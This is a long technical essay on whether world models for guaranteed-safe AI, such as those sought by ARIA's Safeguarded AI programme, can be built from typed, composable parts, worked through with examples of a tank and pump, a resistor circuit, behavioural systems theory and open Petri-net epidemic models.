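# Whether models of physical and social environments can be built from typed, composable parts

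## What guaranteed-safe AI requires of a world model

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for making AI systems safe by mathematical proof, or something close to it. Current practice relies on testing, which shows only how a system behaved on the inputs tried. Under these proposals, a developer describes mathematically the environment in which the system will act, specifies which outcomes are acceptable, and looks for a proof that the system will produce only those outcomes. The description of the environment is called a world model, and much of the difficulty lies in writing it. For an AI system that balances a power grid, the world model has to cover generators, weather and the habits of millions of customers, and no single person knows all of that. One idea from engineering is to have specialists write smaller models of the subjects they know and join these models at declared points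 of contact. It is an open question whether this works for physical systems, and whether it works for social ones at all.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named and defined this family of approaches. A system qualifies if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components together produce that guarantee. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its environment. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, for instance by setting an upper limit on the probability that somebody gets hurt. The *verifier* provides evidence that the system meets the specification. Ideally this evidence is a formal proof that anyone can recheck. Otherwise it may be a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation.

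Some useful properties of AI systems can be proved without a world model. A proof that tiny changes to a picture never change an image classifier's label, for example, requires no knowledge of roads or pedestrians. Physical harm, however, happens outside the machine. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), concludes that defining safety for a system in the real world first requires modelling the dynamics of its environment.

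The programme's first call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), gives the guarantee a form that fits on one line. Modellers rarely know exact probabilities, so they write down a whole class $\mathcal{M}$ of probabilistic models, and the verifier has to show that

$$P_m(\text{harm}) \le r \quad \text{for every } m \in \mathcal{M},$$

where $r$ is the level of risk that society accepts. The real environment appears nowhere in that line. The theorem bears on reality only if some member of $\mathcal{M}$ matches the environment, or if $\mathcal{M}$ allows at least everything the environment can do. A model with the latter property is an over-approximation, and Dalrymple and colleagues ask for one wherever it is feasible. It has a price. Every widening of $\mathcal{M}$ makes the bound harder to prove, and a model in which anything can happen is certain to include reality and useless for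 showing that a system is safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proven safe for $n$ steps will be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this bound is about 0.90 after 100 steps and about 0.37 after 1,000, even if the proof is flawless. The proof does not provide $\epsilon$, which has to be estimated from experience. They therefore recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, with a backup controller ready to bring things to a safe state, since some controllers, such as that of a moving car, can't simply be switched off. This limits the damage from a wrong model, but the backup controller also needs a world model, though one with weaker assumptions.

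Dalrymple and colleagues also rank the ways of obtaining a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. At Level 0 there is no explicit model, only assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. At Level 2 a machine-learned generator proposes causal models, and people check whether it assigns enough credence to models that scientists have written. At Level 3 human experts audit the causal models in full. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. One system may mix levels, which assumes that its model is already divided into parts with known boundaries. It might use Level 5 for its sensors and a much weaker level for its dealings with people, since hand-written models of human users or the world economy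 may never be accurate enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complicated for this approach. The first is that a world model can represent its own uncertainty. The second is that an AI system able to execute complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. The second reply is not enough, because a dangerous planner only has to predict the consequences of the plan it chose, and may do so with an opaque neural network, while a verifier has to bound everything that might go wrong, using a model that people can inspect. The approach therefore also requires that people could understand a world model accurate enough for the purpose. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an earlier draft under Dalrymple's online name, davidad, calls this claim the Scientific Sufficiency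 Hypothesis.

### Why proponents want the model in parts

The simplest reason to build a world model from parts is that the knowledge it needs is divided among specialists. ARIA wants one framework to describe power lines, radio channels, goods in transit, epidemics and the delays of business processes. Specialists in these subjects use different mathematics, and ARIA's call treats their ignorance of one another's abstractions as part of the problem. But the systems they study affect one another, as in Dalrymple's example of a lockdown during an epidemic changing the pattern of demand on the power grid. An epidemiologist and a grid engineer could write their models separately and would need to agree only on what passes between them, perhaps the number of people at home each hour.

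The need for audit is another reason to build the models from parts. Dalrymple describes the models as a "root of trust" for certification, so teams of humans have to check them, and a team can check a module but could not check a model of a nation's infrastructure all at once. He likened the human share of the work to code review. He wanted a version-control system, like those programmers use to record changes to a program, to track which stakeholders had reviewed each part of the model and where they agreed to disagree. The comparison is fair up to a point, but reviewers can approve every line of a program without finding out what the lines do together.

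Models also go out of date. Grid operators, for example, must keep adding new rooftop solar panels to theirs, and redoing the safety proof for the entire network each time would be impractical. In its call, ARIA therefore asks that a small change to one component need only small changes to the whole model and its proofs. In a later call for software teams, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA commissioned distributed version control for world models, automatic type-checking, and interfaces for domain experts to review and edit the models.

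Reuse adds further requirements. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, imagines one team building on a component that another team has verified, or a regulator accepting a vendor's safety case. For either to work, the proof has to come with the component, and the recipient needs good reason to believe that it applies to that exact component.

The technical benefit of composable parts is that an engineer can split the proof that a whole system is safe into smaller proof obligations, one for each component, and discharge them separately. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that many AI components have no formal specification to check. For example, engineers can state formally what a safe self-driving car does on the road, but they cannot always state what correct object recognition is. Sanjit Seshia, a co-author of the paper, and his collaborators have proposed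 techniques that automatically infer how to divide a system into parts and what contracts should hold between them. This helps the analysis scale, but the parts may not be ones that any expert would have chosen.

### A tank and a pump

A small waterworks is enough to fix the vocabulary. A tank has a floor area of 5 square metres and holds water to a level of $h$ metres. Water enters at a rate $q$ and households draw it off at a rate $d$, both in cubic metres per hour, so

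$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{q-d}{5}.$$

This equation does not determine $q$ and $d$, because they depend on what the pipes connect to. The tank is therefore an *open system*, meaning a system described together with the points where other systems can act on it or it can act on them. Its *interface* is the set of variables at those points: the inflow, the outflow and the water level, which a float measures. Each variable has a *type*, a label that determines what can connect to it. The inlet has the type "water flow in cubic metres per hour" and the float has the type "height in metres", so a computer can reject a connection between them before anyone solves an equation.

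The pump is an open system too. It delivers 10 cubic metres an hour when it runs, and a switch starts it when the reported level drops below 1 metre and stops it when the level passes 2 metres. *Composition* joins the two systems at matching interfaces, the pump's outlet to the tank's inlet and the float to the switch. The result still has unconnected interfaces, such as the households' taps and the pump's electricity supply, so it is also an open system. Modellers can connect it to a model of the town or the grid, and can repeat the operation as often as they like.

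ARIA's call lists three ways models should compose, and this toy model uses all three. The pump and the tank exist side by side, and the flow in the pipe between them must have the same value for both. The float's output controls the switch. The pump alternates between two modes, on and off.

### Four questions

Enthusiasm for composition often runs together claims that need separate support:

1. **Descriptions.** Do separately written models join into one well-formed model?
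2. **Behaviour.** Does what the whole does follow from what the parts do?
3. **Guarantees.** Do safety proofs for the parts yield a safety proof for the whole?
4. **Invariance.** Does the world contain parts that go on behaving in the same way when their surroundings change?

For the waterworks, the descriptions combine without trouble. Substitute the pump's flow for $q$, add the switching rule, and the joint model is complete.

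Behaviour is harder to derive from the parts. Suppose engineers know each part only from tests with steady inputs. Under a constant net inflow, the tank's level moves in one direction or stays put. With the float held at a fixed height, the pump stays on or stays off. Neither set of records shows a reversal. When the two are joined and households draw 5 cubic metres an hour, the level rises by 1 metre an hour until the pump stops at 2 metres, then falls at the same rate until the pump restarts at 1 metre. This cycle repeats every two hours for as long as demand holds. The test records don't show it, but the full laws of the two parts, including the thresholds, do predict it. Whether the modeller can predict the cycle therefore depends on how much they keep about each part. "Never reverses under steady conditions" is not a *compositional* property, meaning one that can be computed for the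 whole from the same property of the parts and the way they are joined.

Guarantees about components may not combine into a guarantee about the whole system, even when the model keeps the components' full laws so that their behaviour does combine. The pump's maker promises that it will stop within six minutes of the signal, and the tank's maker promises that the float will signal at 2 metres, 15 centimetres below the rim. Both promises are true. By day, with water flowing out, the level rises another 10 centimetres before the pump stops, and the tank does not overflow. But if the last tap closes while the pump is running, the level rises at 2 metres an hour, gains 20 centimetres in those six minutes, and the tank overflows. A rim at 2.25 metres would prevent this, but nobody can work that out from either promise alone, because the calculation needs the pump's flow and delay, the tank's floor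 area and the worst possible demand. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis lists as an open question whether a composite system's safety proof can be built from the safety proofs of its components. Guarantees can also succeed where behaviour is hard to compute. Here, the worst-case rate of rise limits the overshoot without anyone having to trace the cycle.

With the higher rim the proof is sound, but it assumes that the pump delivers 10 cubic metres an hour, the figure the manufacturer measured on a test bench. Some years later the utility raises the pressure in the main that feeds the pump. The pump now delivers 14 cubic metres an hour and the level reaches 2.28 metres, even though every step of the proof was correct. The households may change as well. Because the supply is so reliable, they plant gardens and draw 12 cubic metres an hour, more than the original pump can deliver, and the tank runs dry.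 In that case the success of the composite system changed something it was connected to. Dalrymple and colleagues note a similar possibility with autonomous vehicles: human drivers may drive more aggressively around them once they are used to them, and the vehicles' earlier safety record would then no longer be a reliable guide. Mathematics can settle the questions of description, behaviour and guarantee for a given class of models, but settling invariance takes evidence about the pump, the utility and the households.

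### ARIA's programme and its changes of course

Safeguarded AI is the largest attempt so far to make a world model of this kind practical. At a meeting in Birmingham in March 2024, its researchers looked for a mathematical language for writing one. Dalrymple (2024), in *Programme Discussion Report*, criticized existing languages for digital twins, which are software models of particular pieces of equipment. He named Modelica, in which engineers describe physical systems with equations, and Microsoft's Digital Twins Definition Language (DTDL). In his view, neither can adequately express or version-control probabilistic models of real systems, let alone proofs about neural networks that control them. He gave no worked comparison. One proposal from the meeting was to put interfaces along one axis of a mathematical structure and systems along the other. The double operadic theory of systems develops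 this arrangement.

Dalrymple had in mind the precedent of the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd published in 1970. Codd treated data as tables and defined operations that take tables and return tables, and the query language SQL was based on this model. In its call, ARIA hoped for a comparable effect on uncertain knowledge. Composing open systems does give an open system, just as joining tables gives a table. But joining a table to another doesn't change whether its rows are true, while connecting a pump to a tank makes the pump do things that it did not do on the bench.

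ARIA put theory first because, according to the call, most of the programme depended on whether that work made progress. The most ambitious goal was a "coherent composite" of models covering every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. For first applications, the thesis more cautiously proposed problems that science already understands in principle and where small differences in starting conditions do not dominate the outcome. Stable parts are most likely to exist in such problems.

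ARIA changed the plan in November 2025. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire the skills he had meant to pay a specialised team to develop. ARIA cancelled the selection of that team and broadened the mathematical toolkit instead. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall. According to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, the agency later dropped a planned call for applications in cyber-physical systems such as power grids and is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

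Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, keeps the comparison with Codd and describes the theory as a bet on "categorical and diagrammatic foundations". Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how things connect and combine. She argues that circuits, program syntax trees and many scientific models are all diagrams in the category-theoretic sense, so one framework can represent them all. That is a good reason to expect descriptions to combine. She also credits this common form with making compositional reasoning work, but that larger claim needs results about behaviour and guarantees. She acknowledges that as machines take over writing proofs, trust and risk concentrate in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, including the world model.

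Cybersecurity is a sensible and relatively easy place to begin, because programmers already design software in modules with declared interfaces, and a module's code stays the same when its neighbours change. Ammann cites a programme at the American defence research agency DARPA in which verified components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained attack by professional testers, even aboard a manned helicopter. Success in cybersecurity would be good evidence that guarantees can be combined, but weak evidence that epidemics or markets have stable parts. Even software depends on physical hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of that hardware, which the proofs had taken for granted.

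## Systems as constraints on shared variables

Joining the pump to the tank was easy because water clearly flows from one to the other. Many physical connections have no such direction, and the control theorist Jan Willems argued that modellers should not have to invent one. From the 1980s he developed the behavioural approach, in which a model specifies what can happen and connecting two systems requires their shared variables to have the same values in both. His survey *The Behavioral Approach to Open and Interconnected Systems* (2007) starts from the engineer Rudolf Kalman's maxim that once you get the physics right, the rest is mathematics. Willems doubted that the standard models in his field got the physics right. His approach has since become a starting point for much of the mathematics of composing models.

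### Models that rule things out

In the behavioural approach, a system is a pair $(\mathbb{U}, \mathcal{B})$. The universe $\mathbb{U}$ contains every outcome we could describe before knowing any laws. The *behaviour* $\mathcal{B} \subseteq \mathbb{U}$ contains the outcomes that the laws allow. Jan Polderman and Willems therefore describe a model as an "exclusion law" in their textbook, quoted in *Relational Composition of Physical Systems* (Lynch, 2022). Kepler's laws exclude planetary orbits that are not ellipses. An economist's production function excludes finished goods for which nobody supplied the materials and labour.

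When a system changes over time, each outcome is a history, or trajectory. For the tank, the universe contains every combination of histories for the level $h$, the inflow $q$ and the households' demand $d$, including physically impossible ones in which the tank fills while the taps run and nothing flows in. The behaviour contains only the combinations that satisfy $dh/dt = (q-d)/5$. For example, with an inflow of 10 cubic metres an hour and a demand of 5, it includes a history in which the level rises by 1 metre an hour, but not one in which the level stays constant. Willems defined dynamical systems as families of trajectories in *From time series to linear system* (1986), and showed that the input/output systems familiar to engineers are particular ways of representing such families.

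Different equations can describe the same behaviour. For example, $V = 100I$ and $I = V/100$ allow exactly the same voltages and currents. Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *On the Abstract Structure of the Behavioral Approach to Systems Theory*, take this to mean that the real properties of a system belong to its behaviour and not to the equations used to describe it. Two teams' world models may therefore agree completely even if their equations look nothing alike, but an auditor has to compare the sets of solutions to find out.

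### Tearing, zooming and linking

Willems's modelling procedure has three steps. Tearing divides a system into subsystems, zooming models each subsystem separately, and linking specifies how they interact. Willems's *Remarks on Modeling Interconnected Systems* represents the layout as a graph whose vertices are subsystems and whose edges are connections between their terminals, such as wires, pipes or bolts. Edges with a subsystem at only one end represent terminals left open to the outside world. Any vertex can contain a graph of its own, so one engineer can treat a pumping station as a single component of a water network while another models the motors and valves inside it.

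Each connection usually adds two equations. When two electrical terminals connect, their potentials are equal, $V_1 = V_2$, and their currents sum to zero, $I_1 + I_2 = 0$, where current flowing into a device is positive. Similarly, when two pipes connect, their pressures are equal and their flows sum to zero.

In set terms, joining two systems that have the same universe means intersecting their behaviours, since an outcome of the whole has to satisfy the laws of both parts:

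$$(\mathbb{U}, \mathcal{B}_1) \text{ joined to } (\mathbb{U}, \mathcal{B}_2) \;=\; (\mathbb{U}, \mathcal{B}_1 \cap \mathcal{B}_2).$$

Usually the systems share only some of their variables. To combine them, Adam and Dahleh add each system's private variables to the other's universe, leave the added variables unconstrained, and then intersect the two systems. The tank's equation, for example, places no restriction on the pump's electricity supply.

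A joined model soon fills up with variables that nobody outside it cares about. The teaching notes for DISC's *Behavioral Systems Theory* (2026), a course for Dutch doctoral students, distinguish *manifest* variables, which the model is meant to describe, from *latent* variables, which the modeller introduced along the way. If $\mathcal{B}_f$ is the full behaviour, with both sorts of variable, the manifest behaviour is

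$$\mathcal{B} = \{\, u : (u, \ell) \in \mathcal{B}_f \text{ for some } \ell \,\}.$$

A manifest outcome is possible if some values of the latent variables would account for it. For certain classes of equations, algorithms can eliminate the latent variables, leaving equations that contain only manifest ones. This makes a large model usable, but eliminating latent variables too early can produce unexpected results when the system is combined with another.

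### A resistor and a source

We can illustrate the whole procedure with a circuit that connects a 100-ohm resistor to a 12-volt source with an internal resistance of 50 ohms. The universe is the set of all pairs $(V, I)$, where $V$ is the voltage across the two terminals where the devices connect and $I$ is the current from the source into the resistor.

The resistor obeys Ohm's law, $V = 100I$. Zooming in on the source reveals an ideal 12-volt cell in series with a 50-ohm resistance. Let $W$ be the voltage lost inside, so that $V = 12 - W$ and $W = 50I$. $W$ is a latent variable, and eliminating it gives $V = 12 - 50I$. On its own, each device allows infinitely many pairs, which form a straight line on a graph. Linking them leaves only the point where the lines cross:

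$$100I = 12 - 50I, \qquad I = 0.08 \text{ A}, \qquad V = 8 \text{ V}.$$

The figure of 8 volts comes from the two laws together, and it would change if either device were connected to something else.

The constraints from two parts can contradict each other. If the matching terminals of an ideal 12-volt cell and an ideal 9-volt cell are connected directly, the joint model requires that $V = 12$ and $V = 9$, so no behaviour satisfies it. A computer that checks only the types of the terminals would accept the connection, because both sides are voltages. A verifier could then prove that no wire ever overheats, but only because the model contains no trajectories. The contradiction comes from treating the cells as ideal. If each cell has 50 ohms of internal resistance, the model predicts 10.5 volts and a current of 0.03 amperes from the stronger cell into the weaker. Anyone who assembles a world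 model from parts therefore has to check that the parts' constraints can be satisfied together before trusting a safety proof about the model.

### Which variable is the input?

The calculation above works without deciding whether voltage drives current through the resistor or current produces a voltage across it. Willems thought that physics does not determine which. Ohm's law, Newton's second law and the gas law all state which values can occur together, but not which value causes which. "A physical system is not a signal processor," he wrote. He thought his field neglected physics because researchers were drawn to mathematics and judged results by their mathematical depth and difficulty.

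The choice of arrows can determine whether a simulation converges. Suppose a program simulates the two devices separately and passes numbers back and forth until they settle. If it computes the source's voltage from the current and the resistor's current from the voltage, starting from zero current, it gets voltages of 12, 6, 9 and 7.5, which converge to 8. If it uses the opposite directions and starts from zero volts, it gets 24, −24, 72 and −120, and the values keep growing in magnitude. An engineer might wrongly conclude that the circuit is unstable, when the instability comes from the method of calculation. Solving both equations at once gives 8 volts whichever way the arrows are drawn.

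Willems's favourite example of a connection that is difficult to represent with arrows was welding two masses together. A free mass naturally takes force as input and gives position as output. Once the masses are welded, their positions must be equal and the forces between them must cancel. This connects output to output and input to input, which the rules of signal-flow diagrams forbid. The same problem would arise if the waterworks added a second tank, because each tank takes a flow as input and gives the pressure at its base as output. If a short, wide pipe joins the bases of two tanks at the same height, with floors of 5 and 3 square metres, the pressures must match and the flows in the pipe must cancel. Variable sharing directly gives the correct result, that the pair fills like one tank with a floor of 8 square metres. This is a strong argument for using variable sharing in a library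 of reusable models, because whoever writes a tank model can't know what others will later connect to it.

Some connections do have a direction. The float sends a signal to the pump's switch, and the switch has no effect on the float. Willems accepted arrows for signal processing and for some parts of feedback control. The behavioural approach can start without arrows and still describe these connections, since any function from inputs to outputs is also a set of allowed input-output pairs. Once the behaviour is known, a modeller can often divide the variables into inputs and outputs.

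A more serious worry is that a set of allowed outcomes seems to contain no causes, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues want most world models to be causal, so that they predict what happens when an AI system intervenes. Willems, in *The Behavioral Approach to Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, treats control as one more interconnection, so intervening on a system means attaching another system to it. A behavioural model can then predict the effects of an intervention, but only if its author included a terminal where that intervention enters. For example, a model of a barometer might have two variables, the needle's reading and the air pressure, and allow only matching values. Suppose someone pushes the needle down with a finger, and the modeller represents this by adding the constraint that the reading is low. The combined model then allows only trajectories with low air pressure, which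 wrongly implies that pushing the needle lowers the pressure. Including the force on the needle as a third variable fixes the error, because the reading can then depend on pressure and force together.

### A complete calculus for linear systems

For one class of systems, the match between diagrams and behaviours is exact. *A categorical approach to open and interconnected dynamical systems* (Fong, Sobociński and Rapisarda, 2015) covers *linear time-invariant* (LTI) systems in which time advances in whole steps and has no beginning or end. A behaviour is linear if adding two allowed trajectories, or multiplying one by a constant, gives another allowed trajectory. It is time-invariant if shifting an allowed trajectory earlier or later leaves it allowed. The behaviour must also be complete, meaning that a trajectory is allowed if every finite stretch of it matches a stretch of some allowed trajectory.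 A rule such as "the signal eventually dies out" fails this condition, because no finite stretch of a signal could violate it.

The resistor is an LTI system, and so is the tank if someone records its level once an hour. The 12-volt source is not quite one, because a linear system must allow all its variables to be zero at once. Engineers get around this by treating the 12 volts as another variable $E$, writing $V = E - 50I$ and setting $E$ afterwards. No similar change works for the pump, because its switch makes it behave differently below 1 metre and above 2 metres.

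Fong and colleagues draw LTI systems as string diagrams, in which wires connect a small stock of boxes. The boxes add two signals, copy a signal, multiply it by a constant or delay it by one step, and each also has a mirror image. A set of rules allows one fragment of a diagram to replace another. For example, a box that doubles a signal followed by one that triples it can be replaced by a box that multiplies by six. The calculus is *sound* because no rule changes the behaviour that a diagram describes. It is *complete* because whenever two diagrams describe the same behaviour, the rules can turn one into the other. In the theorem's phrase "sound and fully complete", "fully" means that every LTI behaviour has a diagram. The translation from diagrams to behaviours is also a *functor*, so joining two diagrams and then working out the behaviour gives the same result as working out the two behaviours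 and then joining them.

So for LTI systems, descriptions can be combined, and the behaviour of the whole follows from the behaviour of the parts. The theorem is also useful for auditing. Each LTI system has an essentially unique standard form, so two teams who have drawn the same amplifier differently can reduce both diagrams to that form and compare them. A match would show that the diagrams are equivalent, but not that they describe the amplifier accurately.

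Correct rules must account for starting conditions, but earlier diagram calculi assumed that every delay box starts at zero. Fong and colleagues give a small circuit with two delays that, under this assumption, always outputs what it receives, so under the older rules it is provably equal to a plain wire. If the delays start at 1 and 2 instead, an input of −1, 1, −1, 1 produces an output of −2, 2, −2, 2. Physical systems seldom start from zero, so a proof using the older rules could be wrong for any machine that was already running.

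The same circuit shows how joining systems can affect *controllability*. In Willems's definition, a system is controllable if, for any two allowed trajectories, it can follow the first up to a chosen moment and, after some finite delay, follow the second from then on. The circuit's input $x$ and output $y$ obey

$$x(t) + x(t-1) = y(t) + y(t-1).$$

Suppose $x$ and $y$ are the daily shipments of two warehouses whose contract requires their totals over any two consecutive days to match. If the first warehouse ships 3 tonnes more than the second on Monday, the second must ship 3 tonnes more than the first on Tuesday, the first must do so again on Wednesday, and so on indefinitely. Neither manager can make the daily shipments equal without breaking the contract.

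Each warehouse is controllable on its own, because its manager can choose any shipments and the two-day total follows. The joined system is not controllable once the contract makes the two totals a shared variable, so controllability is not a compositional property. Fong and colleagues give a sufficient test for it. One writes each controllable part as a driving signal that determines all its other variables, then examines only the junction where the two parts have to agree. If the junction is controllable, the joined system is too. In the warehouse example, the driving signals are the shipments and the junction is the contract, which fails the test. Failing the test does not by itself prove that the whole is uncontrollable, but here the perpetual alternation does. The corresponding conditions for systems with many inputs and outputs are rather complicated when stated without diagrams.

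This matters for the backup controllers that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, because certifying that each component of a power grid can be steered into a safe state would not establish that the whole grid can be.

### Following the energy

Sharing variables makes two systems agree at their interface, but the general theory places no limit on what a component may do there. For example, a model of a pump that creates energy from nothing could still be connected to a model of a tank. *Port-Hamiltonian systems* add the missing accounting of energy. Arjan van der Schaft and collaborators developed most of the theory of these systems, and Lynch's thesis gives a category-theoretic treatment of how they compose.

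A port-Hamiltonian system has a function $H$ that assigns an energy to each of its states. It meets other systems at ports, and each port carries a pair of variables, an *effort* and a *flow*, whose product is power. A capacitor is the simplest case. With charge $q$ and capacitance $C$ it stores the energy $H = q^2/2C$, and differentiating with respect to time gives

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{q}{C}\,\frac{dq}{dt} = VI,$$

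because $q/C$ is the voltage and $dq/dt$ is the current. The stored energy changes at exactly the rate at which power crosses the port. When two electrical ports meet, the voltages are equal and the currents cancel, so $V_1I_1 + V_2I_2 = 0$ and the connection itself neither creates nor destroys energy. In the resistor circuit, 0.64 watts leave the source's terminals and 0.64 watts enter the resistor.

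Since power has the same unit everywhere, it also links different branches of physics. An ideal motor turns volts times amperes into torque times angular velocity, and the number of watts on both sides has to match. For this to work, the variables at a port need more careful selection than Willems's linking rules require:

| Connection | Equal on both sides (Willems) | Adds up to zero (Willems) | Multiplied to give power (Lynch) |
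|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical | potential | current | voltage × current |
| Mechanical, in a line | position | force | force × velocity |
| Hydraulic | pressure | mass flow | pressure × volume flow |
| Thermal | temperature | heat flow | temperature × entropy flow |

Only the electrical row uses the same pair throughout. A heat flow is already a power, so multiplying it by a temperature does not give a power. Two engineers could each follow an accepted convention for a thermal interface and still build models that do not fit together. The names "effort" and "flow" can also mislead, because voltage looks like the effort for a capacitor but like the flow for an inductor. Modellers therefore have to fix one choice for all electrical components.

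Lynch's treatment covers reversible systems and thermodynamic equilibrium, and he left non-equilibrium thermodynamics for later. Energy accounting is also limited to physical systems. Epidemics and markets have flows of people and money, but nobody has found an effort variable that converts every such flow into a single conserved quantity, so a modeller who joins an epidemic to a market has no equivalent of power to add up.

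### How far the approach reaches

Willems's definition of joining applies to any sets, including the behaviour of the pump with its switch, but fewer methods exist for computing with it outside the linear case. The theorem of Fong and colleagues depends on linearity, and an ordinary epidemic model is nonlinear because new infections depend on the number of infectious people multiplied by the number still susceptible. Port-Hamiltonian theory covers nonlinear systems and provides energy accounts and a way to compose models, but it does not provide a complete calculus for deciding when two models agree.

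A behaviour is a set of allowed trajectories, so it also separates possible outcomes from impossible ones without assigning them probabilities. The guarantee ARIA wants is an upper limit on the probability of harm. Willems later extended his approach to open stochastic systems, though he distrusted the way engineers used probability. He asked why a communication channel should corrupt a fixed fraction of the digits sent through it, and where such regularity would come from. The same question applies to any probability that someone put into a world model for convenience.

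The most ordinary difficulty is that a shared variable has to mean the same thing in both parts. *The Algebra of Open and Interconnected Systems* (Fong, 2016) describes a resistor by the potential and the current at each of its two ends. A 100-ohm resistor with 8 volts at one end and 0 at the other carries 0.08 amperes. It carries the same current with 108 volts at one end and 100 at the other, because the current depends only on the difference. Willems points out that instruments can measure only such differences. A potential therefore has a value only relative to a point chosen as zero. If two teams choose different zeros and then join their models by writing $V_1 = V_2$, the joined model is false even though it is well formed.

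Connecting two models through a shared variable is a mistake if the variable means something different in each. In a circuit, an electrician can find this mistake with a voltmeter. It is harder to find when the number of people at home each hour connects an epidemiologist's model to a grid engineer's. The epidemiologist may count students in dormitories because they can infect one another there, while the grid engineer may leave them out because the university pays for their electricity on a commercial tariff. Both variables are whole numbers of people, updated hourly, so checking that their formats match would not reveal the difference.

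## Typed interfaces and wiring diagrams

A world model with hundreds of parts needs an exact record of what connects to what. Engineers usually record this in drawings and rely on colleagues to fill in any gaps. A computer cannot fill them in, so it needs a *wiring diagram*, a drawing that, given the parts, determines a single combined system. The string diagrams of Fong and colleagues do this for linear systems. Models of epidemics and control software need more than linear systems, and mathematicians have developed two main styles of diagram for them. In one, systems share a quantity, as two connected tanks share a pressure. In the other, one system sends a signal to another, as the float does to the pump's switch.

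### An epidemic in two parts

Epidemiologists often sort people into those who are susceptible to a disease (S), infected (I) or recovered (R). A *Petri net* is a diagram of how people move between such groups. It has a finite set of *species*, here the three groups, and a finite set of *transitions*, the events that change them. Each transition has lists of the species it consumes and produces. Infection consumes one susceptible and one infected person and produces two infected people, written $S + I \to 2I$. Recovery turns an infected person into a recovered one, written $I \to R$.

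To get equations from the net, a modeller gives each transition a rate constant and assumes that its speed is proportional to the amount of each species it consumes. Chemists call this the law of mass action. If $x_i$ is the amount of species $i$, then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_{\tau} r_\tau \,\bigl(t_i(\tau) - s_i(\tau)\bigr) \prod_j x_j^{\,s_j(\tau)}.$$

The sum runs over the transitions $\tau$, each with rate constant $r_\tau$. Here $s_i(\tau)$ and $t_i(\tau)$ are the numbers of copies of species $i$ that $\tau$ consumes and produces. For example, infection consumes one infected person and produces two, for a net gain of one.

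*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) defines an *open* Petri net as a Petri net with an interface, which consists of a finite set of ports and a function that assigns to each port the species it exposes. Suppose one team writes the infection part, with a rate constant of 0.3 per day and ports for S and I. Another team writes the recovery part, with a rate constant of 0.1 per day and ports for I and R. Placed side by side, the parts have four ports and four species, because each part still has its own infected population.

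The wiring diagram joins them at three *junctions*. The S port goes to junction 1, both I ports go to junction 2 and the R port goes to junction 3. The joined system gets three ports of its own, one at each junction. Written out, the diagram is a pair of functions into the same set, which mathematicians call a *cospan*:

$$\{S, I, I', R\} \to \{1, 2, 3\} \leftarrow \{S, I, R\}.$$

The left-hand function places the parts' ports and the right-hand function places the outer ones. Species whose ports meet at a junction become one species, and the result is the textbook SIR model. With 99 per cent of people susceptible and 1 per cent infected, each part contributes its own term to the change in I:

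$$\frac{dI}{dt} = (0.3 \times 0.99 \times 0.01) - (0.1 \times 0.01) = 0.00297 - 0.00100 = 0.00197 \text{ per day}.$$

In a city of a million people, that means 2,970 infections and 1,000 recoveries a day, so the number of infected people rises by 1,970 a day.

The contributions add because each part describes only some of the change in $I$. If the teams had written complete equations, $dI/dt = 0.3SI$ and $dI/dt = -0.1I$, joining them as Willems joined behaviours would have kept only the outcomes that satisfy both, which are those where nobody is infected. Sharing a variable in Willems's way requires each part's equation to include an unknown inflow from elsewhere, as the tank's equation did with $q$. The rules for open Petri nets supply that inflow automatically.

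The same two parts can also make a different model. If the R port connects to junction 1 along with the S port, recovered people become susceptible again, which gives the SIS model of a disease that leaves no immunity. It predicts the same rise of 0.00197 on the first day. In the long run, the SIR epidemic dies out, while in the SIS model the disease persists with two thirds of the population infected.

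### From diagrams to equations

John Baez and Blake Pollard proved that gluing open nets together and then writing down the rate equation gives the same result as writing an open rate equation for each net and adding the contributions at the shared species. The translation from open nets to equations is therefore a functor, like the translation from string diagrams to linear behaviours. The proof is in a chapter of Pollard's doctoral dissertation, *Open Markov Processes and Reaction Networks* (2017).

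This makes revisions easy. Suppose a new drug doubles the recovery rate to 0.2 per day. The second team changes its own part, whose contribution becomes −0.00200, and $dI/dt$ falls to 0.00097. Nobody has to recalculate the first team's 0.00297. In its call, ARIA asked for revisions to stay local in this way.

Baez and Pollard proved a similar result for steady states. Their *black-box* functor discards the inside of a part and keeps only the combinations of populations and flows at its ports that let it remain constant. The infection part remains constant if susceptible people arrive at the rate $0.3SI$ and infected people leave at the same rate. The recovery part remains constant if infected people arrive at the rate $0.1I$ and recovered people leave at that rate. Now join the parts and let no infected people enter or leave the whole. Everyone who leaves the first part as infected has to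 enter the second, so

$$0.3SI = 0.1I.$$

Either nobody is infected, or one third of the population is susceptible. In the second case, if 1 per cent of the population is infected, births or migration must add susceptible people equal to 0.1 per cent of the population each day, and the same number of recovered people must leave.

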